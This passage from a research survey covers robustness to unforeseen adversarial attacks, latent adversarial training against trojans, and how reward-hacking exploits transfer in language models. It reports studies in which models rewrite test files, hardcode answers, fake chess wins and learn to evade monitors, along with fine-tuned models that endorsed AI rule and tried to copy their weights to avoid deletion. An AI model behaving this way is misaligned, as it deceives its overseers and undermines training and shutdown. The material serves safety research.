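A flexible network can cause the same problem after adversarial training. Its features could stay almost constant for every change in S and jump just outside S, so we could infer nothing about V(h, T) from a small V(h, S). A guarantee for real networks requires assuming that training doesn't produce such jumps. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether an expansion function exists for neural networks, and that the bound can be too loose to predict the loss.

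To test the assumption, they made 315 measurements for each of two training families, L∞ and L2, using saved copies of 15 networks from different stages of training. In all four pairings of known and unknown attack they tried, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above every point. This supports the assumption for networks of that design and for Lp limits, but it doesn't cover warps or fog.

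The bound concerns only the difference between the two losses, so a poor classifier can also have a small bound. For example, a network that computes identical features for every picture has zero variation and performs equally badly under every attack.

### Variation regularisation in practice

Variation regularisation adds the variation over the known set to the loss in adversarial training:

min over θ of E [ max over x′ ∈ S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) + λ · max over x′, x″ ∈ S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

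The second search uses PGD to move two altered copies of the image apart at once, which adds to the cost of training. In their main experiments, Dai and colleagues let h be the whole network, so the penalty applies to the class scores themselves. These are their results for a small network on CIFAR-10. In the last three columns, the attacker may use either the training attack or the one named, and "any" also includes recolouring and larger L2 changes:

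| Training | Clean | Training attack | L∞ up to 12/255 | Warps | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ up to 8/255 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| The same, with the penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| L2 up to 0.5 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| The same, with the penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

The penalty helps most against warps, which the theorem about Lp limits doesn't cover. The penalty lowers clean accuracy by ten points after L∞ training and by about three after L2 training. Dai and colleagues suspect that it forces a smooth boundary between classes, which keeps the network from fitting some images.

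Combined with perceptual training, the penalty made up for a training limit that was too small. At a limit of 0.5, union accuracy rose from 2.1% to 24.9%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. At a limit of 1, union accuracy rose by one point from 27.8%. Of the two penalised networks, the one trained at the smaller limit is probably more useful, because its union accuracy is about four points lower but its accuracy on unaltered pictures is more than twelve points higher.

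Kaufmann and colleagues later tested both methods on the eight core attacks of their benchmark, using 100 ImageNet classes:

| Training | UA2 |
|---|---|
| Best Lp training | 22.6% |
| Perceptual training | 26.2% |
| Perceptual training with variation regularisation | 29.5% |

Each step adds a little over three points. UA2 is an average, so these gains aren't directly comparable with the jump in union accuracy that Laidlaw and colleagues reported. But the eight attacks are a fairer test of a method meant for unlisted attacks, because several of them, such as Wood, Glitch and Kaleidoscope, look nothing like the families in the earlier tests. The best of the three networks still misclassifies about seven pictures in ten on average.

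### Augmentation with fractals

Data augmentation alters training pictures at random, with no attacker involved. *PixMix* (2021) mixes them with fractals and with feature visualisations, which are synthetic pictures made to activate particular parts of a network. Neither belongs to any class, so the mixed picture keeps its original label.

Kaufmann and colleagues combined this with L∞ training on CIFAR-10. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the original and attacked pictures.

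| Training | Clean | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix alone | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| L∞ up to 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| L∞ up to 4/255 with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| L∞ up to 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| L∞ up to 8/255 with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |

PixMix raises both clean accuracy and UA2, which none of the methods above does reliably. But it has little effect on its own, and the combined results are less impressive next to other baselines in the same paper. L2 training alone reached 45.8% with a different training recipe, and training on a far larger set of generated images reached about 51%. Some of the gain may also come from PixMix's resemblance to the Wood, Gabor and Kaleidoscope attacks, which also lay patterns over a picture.

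Other augmentations helped less on ImageNet. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one picture into another, brought an ordinary ResNet-50 to about 6%. DeepAugment and AugMix combined reached only 1.8%, hardly more than the network scores without them.

### Pretraining without attacks

DINOv2's UA2 of 27.7% came from self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from a very large collection of pictures without labels. Two networks that had trained against L∞ changes score nearly as high, but their strengths lie elsewhere:

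| Model | Adversarial training | Clean | L∞ up to 4/255, PGD | UA2 | Lowest of the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (ViT-large) | No | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% (Snow) |
| ViT-base | L∞ | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-base | L∞ | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | No | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% (JPEG) |

DINOv2 gets 14.3% against JPEG, while the L∞-trained transformer gets 52.6%. Pretraining therefore gave about the same average robustness to unlisted attacks as L∞ training and ten more points of clean accuracy, but almost none of the robustness to L∞ changes. DINOv2's 15.3% against L∞ changes fell to zero under a stronger search.

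The comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining, since DINOv2 is a larger network and learned from different data. Two generations of the ConvNeXt design are a closer match. At about 28 million parameters, the first version has a UA2 of 5.1% and the second 9.8%. At 89 million, both score higher, at 9.7% and 14.9%. The second version adds self-supervised pretraining and a new normalisation layer, and Kaufmann and colleagues didn't separate their effects.

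Given these results, a developer might be able to start from a well-pretrained network and add adversarial training at the end. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tested this with 40 pretrained networks, two forms of adversarial training and three ways of fine-tuning on six small datasets. That makes 1,440 combinations, each with five accuracy measurements, for a total of 7,200. All the fine-tuning used L∞ changes of up to 4/255. The paper calls all five test conditions unseen, but only L1 changes, L2 changes and common corruptions are unseen kinds of change. The other two conditions are unaltered pictures and L∞ changes of the same size as in training.

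The best kind of pretraining depended on how much fine-tuning followed:

- With 50 passes through the data and every parameter free to change, ordinary supervised pretraining on a large labelled collection came first. The winner was a ConvNeXt-base, with an average accuracy of about 66% over the six datasets and five conditions. The best network that had already had adversarial training before fine-tuning came ninth of 80.
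- With only five passes, or with only the last layer free to change, networks with adversarial pretraining took all three top places. The best averages were far lower, at about 41% and 43%.

Adversarial pretraining thus seems most useful to a developer who can't run long adversarial fine-tuning. The ranking in the first case calls for some caution because the study had 26 networks with supervised pretraining and five with adversarial pretraining, which gave the supervised group more chances to produce the winner. The winner was also trained on a larger image dataset than the adversarially pretrained networks. And because the score includes accuracy on unaltered images and under the training attack, a network can rank high without generalising especially well to the other three conditions.

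The average correlation between accuracies under the five conditions was about 0.80 across all the networks, 0.85 for the large ones and 0.61 for the small ones. These results are more encouraging than those on ImageNet-UA, but the tests were also easier. Random noise isn't chosen to make a network fail, and L1 and L2 limits are similar to L∞ limits.

### Attacking a language model's hidden layers

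The methods so far concern pictures, where an attacker can change a pixel slightly. Words can't change slightly, so gradient-based attacks don't carry over directly to language models. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, avoided the problem by attacking the activations inside the network. In latent adversarial training, f is the part of the network up to a chosen layer, g is the rest, and the attacker adds a change δ between them:

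min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

A failure that is hard to trigger through a model's input may be easy to trigger by changing its hidden states directly. Finding the exact phrase that makes a model misbehave could take an enormous search, but every such phrase has to act through the same hidden layers. An attack on those layers may trigger the bad behaviour without anyone knowing the phrase, and training can then weaken that behaviour. The attack also reaches some hidden states that no real input can produce, so it is broader than an input attack but may waste training effort.

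Casper and colleagues withheld two kinds of failure from training: a set of attacks on inputs, and trojans, which are hidden responses that someone plants by tampering with the training data. They first fine-tuned each network on poisoned data so that eight triggers would set off a chosen wrong output. Then they fine-tuned it on clean data without the triggers, using latent attacks, ordinary input attacks or random changes to the hidden layer. For text, the input attacks changed the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in the first layer.

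| Task | Network | Withheld attacks | Result against input-space training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures | ResNet-50 | 18 attacks from ImageNet-UA | 68% more improvement |
| Spotting text about injuries | DeBERTa-v3-large | Adversarial passages written by people | 1.1% more improvement |

For each method, Casper and colleagues trained several networks at different attack sizes, plotted accuracy on clean data against accuracy under the withheld attacks, and measured the area beneath the best combinations. The percentages compare how much each method enlarged that area. Such a ratio can be large just because the alternative gained little, and here most of the networks trained on Lp input attacks became less robust to the 18 withheld attacks. The result for text is positive but very small.

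In the picture task, latent training was also better at removing trojans when the trigger was a patch (68% more improvement), but barely better when it was a natural object already in the picture (1.5%). The text-generation experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and was run on two datasets of preferred and undesirable replies. With the same eight trojans, latent training removed them better on one dataset and input-space training was better on the other. Every method entrenched the trojans further under some settings.

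They describe latent training as less predictable than input-space training and sensitive to the choice of layer. They tried several layers and kept one that performed well on both clean and attacked inputs. If those attacks included the withheld ones, the test influenced the method. They didn't test jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training and the attacks that most concern developers of language models.

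Later work turned to harmful requests. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version, in which the attacker steers the hidden layers towards a particular harmful behaviour instead of raising the loss in any way it can. The developer has to name that behaviour, which gives up part of the original aim of covering attacks nobody has listed. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation needed by training a small intervention on the hidden activations instead of all the model's parameters. It reports that the intervention should cover the last part of the text and avoid very late layers.

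*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that earlier latent training needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. It proposes training on abstract traits instead, with no examples of specific harmful behaviour. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes the procedure, which uses statements from a personality questionnaire. If a statement describes enjoying other people's distress, for example, the attacker changes the hidden activations to push the model towards agreeing with it, and training teaches the model to keep disagreeing. *Latent Personality Alignment* claims robustness comparable to that of training on specific behaviours, with a thousand times fewer examples. If that holds up, the method's main advantage is that it needs fewer examples, since its robustness is no better. Leaving harmful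 requests out of the training set also makes for a cleaner test of robustness to unforeseen attacks. Dai and colleagues objected that the attack used in perceptual training already contained much of the test, and that objection would be harder to make here.

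## Where the comparison with reward exploits holds and where it fails

Researchers have compared reward hacking with attacks on classifiers since at least 2018. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, published that year, described an agent that learns from a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate the agent's behaviour. Since the reward model has the weaknesses of other networks, the agent might learn to produce inputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, an essay from FAR AI, extends this argument to any helper model that developers use to train or check a main model. When the helper provides the training signal, the main model can increase its reward by finding the helper's weaknesses.

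Other researchers have borrowed methods from work on adversarial robustness. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find responses that fool a reward model, then adds them to its training data. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues train two models against each other. The Hacker learns to score highly on a fixed reward model without the Auditor catching it, and the Auditor learns to use the reward model's internal activations to distinguish good responses from exploits. The researchers then train a third model with the reward R · A^γ, where R is the original reward, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine, and γ sets how severe the correction is. If γ = 2 and R = 0.9, the reward is 0.73 when A = 0.9 and 0.04 when A = 0.2.

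These papers take the idea of an adversary from robustness research. That field's results on transfer between attack families are relevant to a narrower question, which is what to expect when a model trained not to use some exploit types encounters others. The answers below are inferences from those results, except where a source is cited.

### Matching the parts

| Attacks on classifiers | Reward exploits |
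|---|---|
| Attack family | Exploit type |
| Attack search, such as PGD | Exploration in reinforcement learning |
| Attack size | Optimisation pressure |
| Union robustness | Hack rate when every exploit type is available |
| Attack that mixes two families | Exploit that chains two weaknesses |
| Gradient masking | Low measured hack rate caused by a weak detector |
| Lost clean accuracy | Lost task skill |

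The FAR AI essay itself makes the comparison with gradient masking. A main model can learn to look good to its helper without behaving better. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor detects an exploit, the model can avoid the penalty by exploiting less or by exploiting in ways the monitor misses, and the measured hack rate falls either way. Thaman acknowledges a related limit in his benchmark, which uses fixed rules to flag exploits. A manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but he warns that the rules may not catch new strategies from future models.

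The loosest match is between attack size and optimisation pressure, a rough name for how much reinforcement learning a model undergoes and how widely it can search for rewarded behaviour. An L∞ limit of 8/255 determines exactly which images an attacker may produce, but nobody has a unit of optimisation pressure that determines which exploits are within reach. Tramèr and Boneh's theorems and Dai and colleagues' bound on the loss both start from a defined set of permitted changes, so neither applies to exploits.

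Two papers from 2026 recover a precise limit on the adversary by having it change the reward instead. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) has the adversary pick the worst case among all possible true reward functions with a fixed correlation to the proxy, and the model looks for the behaviour that earns the most in that worst case. The correlation acts as the attack size. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and Nishimori (2026) let the adversary alter the reward model's parameters. They calculate the smallest alteration that would make training encourage a response it should discourage, and give less weight to responses where that alteration is small. Both methods protect against errors in the reward without a list of exploits, but neither limit shows which types of exploit a model could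 find.

### Six predictions

1. A countermeasure will work better on the exploit types in its training than on others, so a developer who tests only the trained types will overestimate it. L∞-trained networks on CIFAR-10 looked strong in the same way until an attacker used L1 changes. The prediction is wrong if hack rates on a range of held-out types fall by as large a share of the attainable amount as on the trained types.

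2. Some of the benefit will carry over, with more going to similar types, and the amount may differ between the two directions. L1 training protected CIFAR-10 networks against L∞ changes far better than L∞ training protected them against L1. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, found that training against elastic warps transferred poorly to all four of their other attacks. For exploits, training a model not to rewrite a test file should help more against redefining run_tests() than against copying answers from a hidden file. No transfer at all, complete transfer, or transfer unrelated to similarity would refute this. Experimenters have to rank the types by similarity before they see the results, since otherwise they could find a ranking to fit any pattern. Equal transfer in both directions for one pair would refute nothing, but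 for many pairs it would suggest that the asymmetry is peculiar to images.

3. Past some point, training harder on known types will make the others worse. Strong L∞ training had this effect on the held-out attacks of ImageNet-UA. The earlier paper on transfer found the same with warps of size 4 and above, where further training raised accuracy against large warps and lowered it against every other attack. With exploits, training harder could mean a heavier penalty or more training steps. The prediction fails if the held-out hack rate keeps falling or levels off well after the hack rate on trained types has stopped improving. L2 training on images only levelled off at the largest sizes tested, so this prediction is less secure than the first two.

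4. Adding exploit types to training will reduce those types and do little for the rest unless the added types are diverse. Adding L∞ attacks to L2 training barely changed the scores on held-out attacks. Adding a family can also weaken protection against one already there: when Kang and colleagues trained networks on L∞ attacks and elastic warps together, none matched the score against warps of a network trained on moderate warps alone. A steady fall in the hack rate on unrelated held-out types, as developers add more and more closely related ones, would count against the prediction.

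5. Chained exploits will survive training on each link alone. Suppose a model reads the expected outputs from a settings file and then writes a program that returns them for exactly the inputs in the tests. One countermeasure might teach it not to submit leaked answers directly, and another not to hard-code examples given in the task. Neither would show it the combination. The prediction fails if a model trained on both links separately exploits no more often when the chain is available. The support from images is mixed. Mixing rotations with L∞ noise lowered the accuracy of networks trained on both, but mixing L1 and L∞ changes made almost no difference. A mixed attack also splits one budget between two families, whereas one link of a chained exploit may be useless without the other. Thaman's benchmark has chains, but they link tasks together and do not test this.

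6. Broad pretraining will add transfer that training on particular exploits doesn't. The evidence is DINOv2's high average score without any adversarial training, and it is weaker than it looks. Kang and colleagues found that pretraining on about a billion images raised a network's mean score on held-out attacks only from 13.4 to 19.0. Mixing random alterations into the training pictures raised another network from 13.2 to 23.2. To test the prediction, a developer would apply the same countermeasure to two models that differ only in the breadth of their pretraining, and equal hack rates on held-out types would refute it. There is also a complication that image classifiers lack. Broader pretraining gives a language model a better grasp of what the developer wants, and also more knowledge of how graders work and how to break them.

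### A worked example of partial transfer

The first two predictions need a measure that works across exploit types. In an invented example, a model uses the held-out exploit type in 60% of its attempts before any countermeasure. Training it against other exploit types lowers that rate to 40%. Training a separate copy against the held-out type itself lowers it to 5%.

The countermeasure removed 20 points. Direct training removed 55, which is a reasonable estimate of what was attainable. The transfer is therefore 20/55, or 36%:

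transfer = (rate before − rate after) / (rate before − rate with direct training)

Like UAR, the formula compares a result with what direct training achieves. To copy UAR directly, the developer would score the share of attempts without the exploit. This share is 60% after the countermeasure and 95% after direct training, so the score would be 100 × 60/95, or 63. But the untrained model would already score 100 × 40/95, or 42. Rescaling so that the untrained model scores 0 and the directly trained one scores 100 gives 36 again.

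The reference model matters as much here as it did for images. Suppose a second exploit type also falls from 60% to 40%, but direct training brings it down only to 35%. Its transfer is 20/25, or 80%, although the fall is the same size. If the hack rate on a held-out type rose from 60% to 71%, the transfer would be −20%, consistent with the third prediction about excessive training.

One pair of measurements isn't enough. The nearest equivalent to UAR's six attack sizes is to measure hack rates after several different amounts of reinforcement learning. The developer also needs to count exploits independently of the monitor used in training. Otherwise, a model that learned to hide exploits from that monitor would get a better result from the formula.

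### The attacker is the model under training

PGD attacks a classifier from outside, and training the classifier doesn't change PGD's objective. In reinforcement learning, however, the countermeasure trains the same model that finds the exploits.

The problem could be easier for reward exploits because the model being trained is also the one searching for them. A model that has learned not to look for exploits produces fewer of every type, including types its developers never thought of, whereas a classifier can't make PGD search less. The model's search is also weaker than PGD. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that an agent can't feed arbitrary inputs to its reward model and has to find a way to bring them about in its environment. Most exploits have to turn up in the model's own attempts before training can reinforce them.

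The weaker search also makes a low hack rate less reassuring than high robust accuracy. The ImageNet-UA attacks did far less harm to an ordinary network when their variables were random than when they were optimised. A hack rate from ordinary training attempts may be closer to the random case, since it depends on what the model happened to try. A longer run or a more capable model might find what the first one missed. The essay *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (August 2026) argues that when people find and fix holes by hand, a fixed amount of human effort has to keep up with rapidly growing machine effort.

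A separate attacker would give a better estimate of the worst case. One example is Beigi and colleagues' Hacker, which is rewarded in training for evading the Auditor. *Preliminary Thoughts On Reward Hacking* (2025), an earlier essay on the same website, proposes giving the attacking model problems that have no honest solution, so that it can earn reward only through exploits, and training a detector on the results. The essay reports no experiments, and it warns that the detector may fail if the attacker's exploits differ from the real model's, which is again the problem of unforeseen attacks.

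### Exploits may share a meaning

People can describe many reward exploits with one phrase, such as "cheating the grader", but no such phrase covers an L∞ pattern and a rotation, except that both fool the classifier. This difference is the one most likely to make the predictions too pessimistic, because if a language model learns to avoid cheating in general, training on a few exploit types could protect against all of them.

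*Preliminary Thoughts On Reward Hacking* divides exploits along similar lines. High-complexity hacks are long, specific and useless elsewhere, such as an odd sequence of moves that triggers a bug in an Atari game. The essay compares these to adversarial examples and expects larger models and more varied training to make them rarer. Low-complexity hacks are short to describe and work in many settings, such as finding the tests and editing them so that they always pass. The 2026 essay places current exploits by frontier models firmly in this second group. If that is right, the comparison with pixel attacks best fits high-complexity hacks, which developers now worry about least.

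A shared meaning also helps with detection. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The 2026 essay argues that a language model given OpenAI's own rules would have recognised the behaviour as wrong, and notes that the agents discussed it in fairly plain English. Recognising it did not require having seen that exploit before. According to the essay, though, such a judgement had no way to affect the reward.

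But because exploits share a meaning, a model can generalize from one exploit to others as easily as it can generalize restraint. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how reward hacking can persist after the surface form of an exploit changes. A model penalized for editing test files could learn not to cheat, not to edit test files, or not to edit them when a monitor is likely to notice, and all three lessons fit the training data. Thaman found that 72% of exploit episodes contained an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Learning not to cheat won't stop a model from taking a shortcut it doesn't regard as cheating.

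An experiment could separate the two views. If exploits behave like attack families, transfer between two types should depend on whether they use the same weakness in the grader. If transfer comes mostly from the exploits' shared meaning, it should be high even between types with nothing technical in common, and the first, second and fourth predictions should all fail.

### An exploit replaces the task

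An adversarial example has the same correct label as the original input. A slightly altered picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog, so adversarial training can always use the original label as its target. Misclassifying the image never lowers the training loss.

An exploit changes what the model is doing. The 2026 essay argues that "hacking" is a misleading word for this, because the model has found the real maximum of the reward it was given, and the mistake lies in the reward. On this account, the honest behaviour developers want is only a local optimum. Training can stay there for a while, but more exploration may lead it to an exploit with a higher reward. Adversarial training has no equivalent, since no network lowers its loss by ceasing to recognise dogs. A countermeasure might therefore stop working if the developer continues reinforcement learning with graders that still reward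 exploits.

The size of this difference depends on the task. If the honest solution is easier than the exploit, reward creates little incentive for the model to switch. *Preliminary Thoughts On Reward Hacking* gives the example of a superintelligent system asked to write quicksort, a standard sorting program. The system would probably find it easier to write the program than to deceive the people testing it. But developers want capable models for difficult tasks, where honest solutions take a lot of effort. Thaman found that models that almost never used exploits on his standard tasks used them more often on harder versions.

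A classifier's input always has a correct label, but some tasks have no honest solution. In the OpenAI incident, according to the 2026 essay, files that the agents needed were missing, so exploits were the only way to earn reward. The essay proposes letting a model appeal by submitting evidence that the task is impossible and a probability that the appeal will succeed. A separate verifier would check the evidence. The model's score for the appeal would depend on the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, so a model that claimed 90% would lose 0.01 if the appeal succeeded and 0.81 if it failed. The essay also proposes random checks for models that should have appealed but did not. The proposal is untested and has no counterpart in adversarial training.

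The defender against exploits also has less information about what counts as right. People could still label most of the altered pictures in ImageNet-UA correctly. With exploits, according to the 2026 essay, some ambiguous cases have no settled answer, and the developer can't simply generate more labels. But the model can collect as much feedback from the reward model as training allows. Training a reward model on every exploit found so far reduces this disadvantage but doesn't eliminate it.

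### Developers can repair a known hole

Developers can't stop an attacker from altering pixels, but they can change the environment that makes a reward exploit possible. If a model can read the grader's files, for instance, they can move the files. When Thaman removed the folder holding the index that a model had copied answers from, the same model solved the task honestly. Across his benchmark, such changes reduced exploits by 87.7% without lowering task success. A good repair can also remove exploits that the developer has never seen. For example, running the tests on a separate machine blocks every exploit that depends on editing them.

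The ability to repair a flawed grader weakens the comparison more for grading code than for human judgement. *Preliminary Thoughts On Reward Hacking* notes that developers would have to foresee every exploit, and that some weaknesses can't be patched. If a model learns from users' reactions, flattering them will probably always be easier than solving their problems. The 2026 essay adds that the number of possible exploits grows as models take on longer tasks in more complicated environments.

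The two sides also disagree about learned reward models. In the discussion under the FAR AI essay, one commenter argues that a reward model doesn't need to withstand every attack, because people keep rating the main model's latest responses, so each new exploit shows up in the ratings and gets corrected. Poor robustness would then require more human feedback but wouldn't make training fail. One author replies that the amount of feedback could be enormous if people have to correct most exploits one by one, and much smaller if each correction also covers similar ones, so it depends on transfer between exploit types.

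The essay suggests that whenever the overseer improves, the developer should return the main model to a checkpoint saved before it learned the exploit and train it again. The overseer then only has to avoid being fooled twice by the same attack. Dai and colleagues' 2025 work on classifiers that adapt to new attacks uses a similar standard, with a grace period after each discovery. Both approaches require someone to notice the exploit. They help much less with tampering, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* separates from exploits of the reward model's judgement. An agent that changes the code or the stored reward value bypasses the reward model, so improving the reward model's judgement doesn't help.

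## Whether learning one reward exploit leads a model to others

If different exploits have a common meaning to a language model, they may also come from a single tendency, such as doing whatever the grader rewards. Penalising one exploit might then reduce others too, if it weakened that tendency. There was less reason to hope for this with attacks on images.

In most experiments on this question, researchers teach a model some exploits, rather than train it to avoid them, and measure how often it then uses others. In 2024, one group did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, using eight sets of multiple-choice tasks in which a dishonest or harmful answer earned the most reward. They trained the model on four sets with fairly mild exploits, such as agreeing with the user's stated opinion. In each of 15 rounds, the model answered every training question five times, and the researchers fine-tuned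 it on its highest-scoring answers. On the four withheld sets, which offered more serious exploits, the rate at which the model exploited the reward rose 2.6-fold on average, though it rose by only 1 percentage point on one set and by 19 on another.

The same researchers also fine-tuned the model on answers written in advance. The control examples, which were honest and harmless, raised the hack rate in most settings too, perhaps because almost any fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards. A higher hack rate after training on exploits is therefore poor evidence of transfer unless it is compared with the rate in a model that received the same amount of harmless training.

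### Finding an exploit and wanting to use it

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the open-model research group EleutherAI, describes djinn, a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 exploit types. Each type has its own flawed grader, and there is one secure grader for comparison. The grader with the easiest flaw accepts any program with a certain string in a comment. One with a harder flaw works out the expected answer from the same input it has just handed to the program. A program that should add up a long list can therefore empty the list and return 0, and the grader will also get 0. Each problem description includes a hint, disguised as a specification, log or error message, from which a model could in principle work out the flaw.

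EleutherAI first tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure graders' rewards grew a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Many of the apparent exploits in that run were genuine attempts at the task with bugs that a limited set of tests had missed.

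The group then switched to fine-tuning on written examples. It used 371 examples of 13 exploit types, about 29 per type, and went through them ten times. The other 13 types were for testing only. Qwen 3 4B proved too weak to study further, and these are the approximate hack rates for two of the larger models on the withheld types:

| Model | Prompt tells it to look for exploits | Prompt does not mention exploits |
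|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 35% | under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 35% | 25% |

The left column mostly measures ability to exploit graders, and the right column mostly measures inclination. After fine-tuning, the two models were about equally able to exploit graders they had not seen before. Without being told to, GPT-OSS exploited them about 70% as often as when it was told to, and Qwen less than 15% as often. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's weaker inclination also explains why reinforcement learning had so little effect on it.

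Fine-tuning seems to have taught the models few new exploits and mostly made them more reliable at those they could already find when told to look. There were a few exceptions, including "mock functionality replacement", which Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B managed only after fine-tuning. The withheld types were also fairly similar to the trained ones, since all 26 are flaws in graders of short programs. The experiment is therefore better evidence of transfer between similar exploits than of transfer in general.

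A later experiment with djinn suggests that knowledge of exploits has a limited effect on whether a model uses them. In August 2026 EleutherAI released *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, a version of Qwen3-8B whose training included about 70,000 synthetic documents about reward hacking and 2,973 describing how djinn's graders can fail. Further training on ordinary chat and coding examples restored some of its usefulness. When the prompt asked for exploits and described the flawed grader, this model exploited the grader in 2.1% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for the original model.

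The model's exploits fell mainly into three of djinn's classes, which were also the original model's three most common. The documents had described other classes, but reading about them did not lead the model to use them. Reinforcement learning then produced near-total exploitation within tens of steps when the training problems contained many flaws from those three classes, but not when they contained few. If the model had learned a general tendency to cheat, the result should have depended less on which flaws the problems contained.

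### Harmless exploits and a game of chess

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues asked whether trivial exploits lead to serious ones. Their dataset has 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 low-stakes tasks, written by GPT-4o and filtered with the same model to remove anything harmful or dishonest. In each, a user asks for something like an email or a poem and explains how they will grade it, for example by checking for polite phrases. The reply does the task badly but scores very well on the stated measure. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4.1 and two Qwen3 models on these dialogues.

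The seven tests were increasingly distant from the training data. Two used withheld examples from the same dataset, and three called for similar tricks, such as repeating a key phrase. In the last two, the model could change the grading itself by choosing a more lenient grader or rewriting its own reward function. The fine-tuned models scored above both baselines on five of the seven tests. One baseline was fine-tuned on dialogues without exploits, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the higher scores.

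The chess experiment was further from the training data. The model plays through a command line, and to cheat it has to read the code that runs the game, find a weakness and alter the environment in several steps to fake a win. The fine-tuned model tried this in 94% of games, even when nobody had suggested it. But when the prompt asked it to cheat, it succeeded only 8% of the time, down from 27% before fine-tuning. Taylor and colleagues attribute the drop to the format of the training data, in which every dialogue has a single reply, because the control model had a similar problem.

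In djinn, fine-tuning made Qwen better at exploiting but not much more inclined to do it. In the chess game, fine-tuning made the model far more inclined to cheat but worse at it. A developer who counted only successful exploits under a prompt that asks for them would have concluded that the chess-playing model had become safer.

Because the user in the dialogues always explains the grading, the models could have learned to optimize whatever measure the prompt mentions, which isn't quite the same as learning to cheat. The chess result is harder to explain this way because the model had to find the weakness itself.

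GPT-4.1 also changed in ways unrelated to grading. It sometimes spoke in favour of AI ruling over humans, and it was more likely to try copying its own weights to avoid deletion. It generally gave such answers less often than models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice. The effect required fine-tuning on the full variety of tasks, and the coding dialogues alone did not produce it. Both the spread of reward hacking and the unrelated misbehaviour persisted when Taylor and colleagues mixed in many dialogues without exploits.

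### From rewriting tests to hardcoding answers

Khalifa and colleagues used an arithmetic environment where a model can either solve a number puzzle or rewrite the files that define and check it. They prepared models for reinforcement learning in this environment by fine-tuning them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of those, fewer than 200, passed by cheating.

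The small share had a large effect. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. After fine-tuning on the contaminated solutions, others did too, and Qwen2.5-7B reached a hack rate of 96%. Llama 3.1 8B's hack rate stayed near zero throughout.

In the puzzle environment, the models learned specific exploits. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the contaminated solutions, cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the check in the test file. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target number to one it could reach.

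Khalifa and colleagues then gave models two sets of ordinary programming problems, showing them up to three tests per problem and hiding the rest. The exploit was to hardcode the answers to the visible tests. For example, one model's program returned the expected 6 or 14 for the two lists in the visible tests and 0 for any other list. On HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, the hack rate of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after reinforcement learning on the puzzles. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 4% to 41%. On the harder LeetCodeDataset, the rates after training were 14% and 10%, respectively.

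Khalifa and colleagues conclude that models generalise a disposition to exploit rewards, since the exploit on the new problems differs from the one in training. The rise in cheating is large, but the argument based on the change of exploit is weaker than it looks. Another language model counted the cheating, using two criteria that both describe hardcoded or copied answers. Neither covers a rewritten test file, so the figures can't show whether the exploit from training carried over as well.

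The hack rate also counts cheating programs as a share of those that pass the visible tests, so it would rise if a model got worse at honest programming. That could not account for much of the increase. If 3 of every 100 passing programs cheat and half of the honest ones stop passing, the rate rises only to about 6%.

### Between flattery and code

Beigi and colleagues measured the spread between exploits with much less in common. Sycophancy, in their tests, means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Length bias means padding answers because the reward model favours long ones, and code gaming means hardcoding outputs or tampering with unit tests. They trained their Hacker on one of these at a time and tested it on all three. The first version of the paper gives these hack rates:

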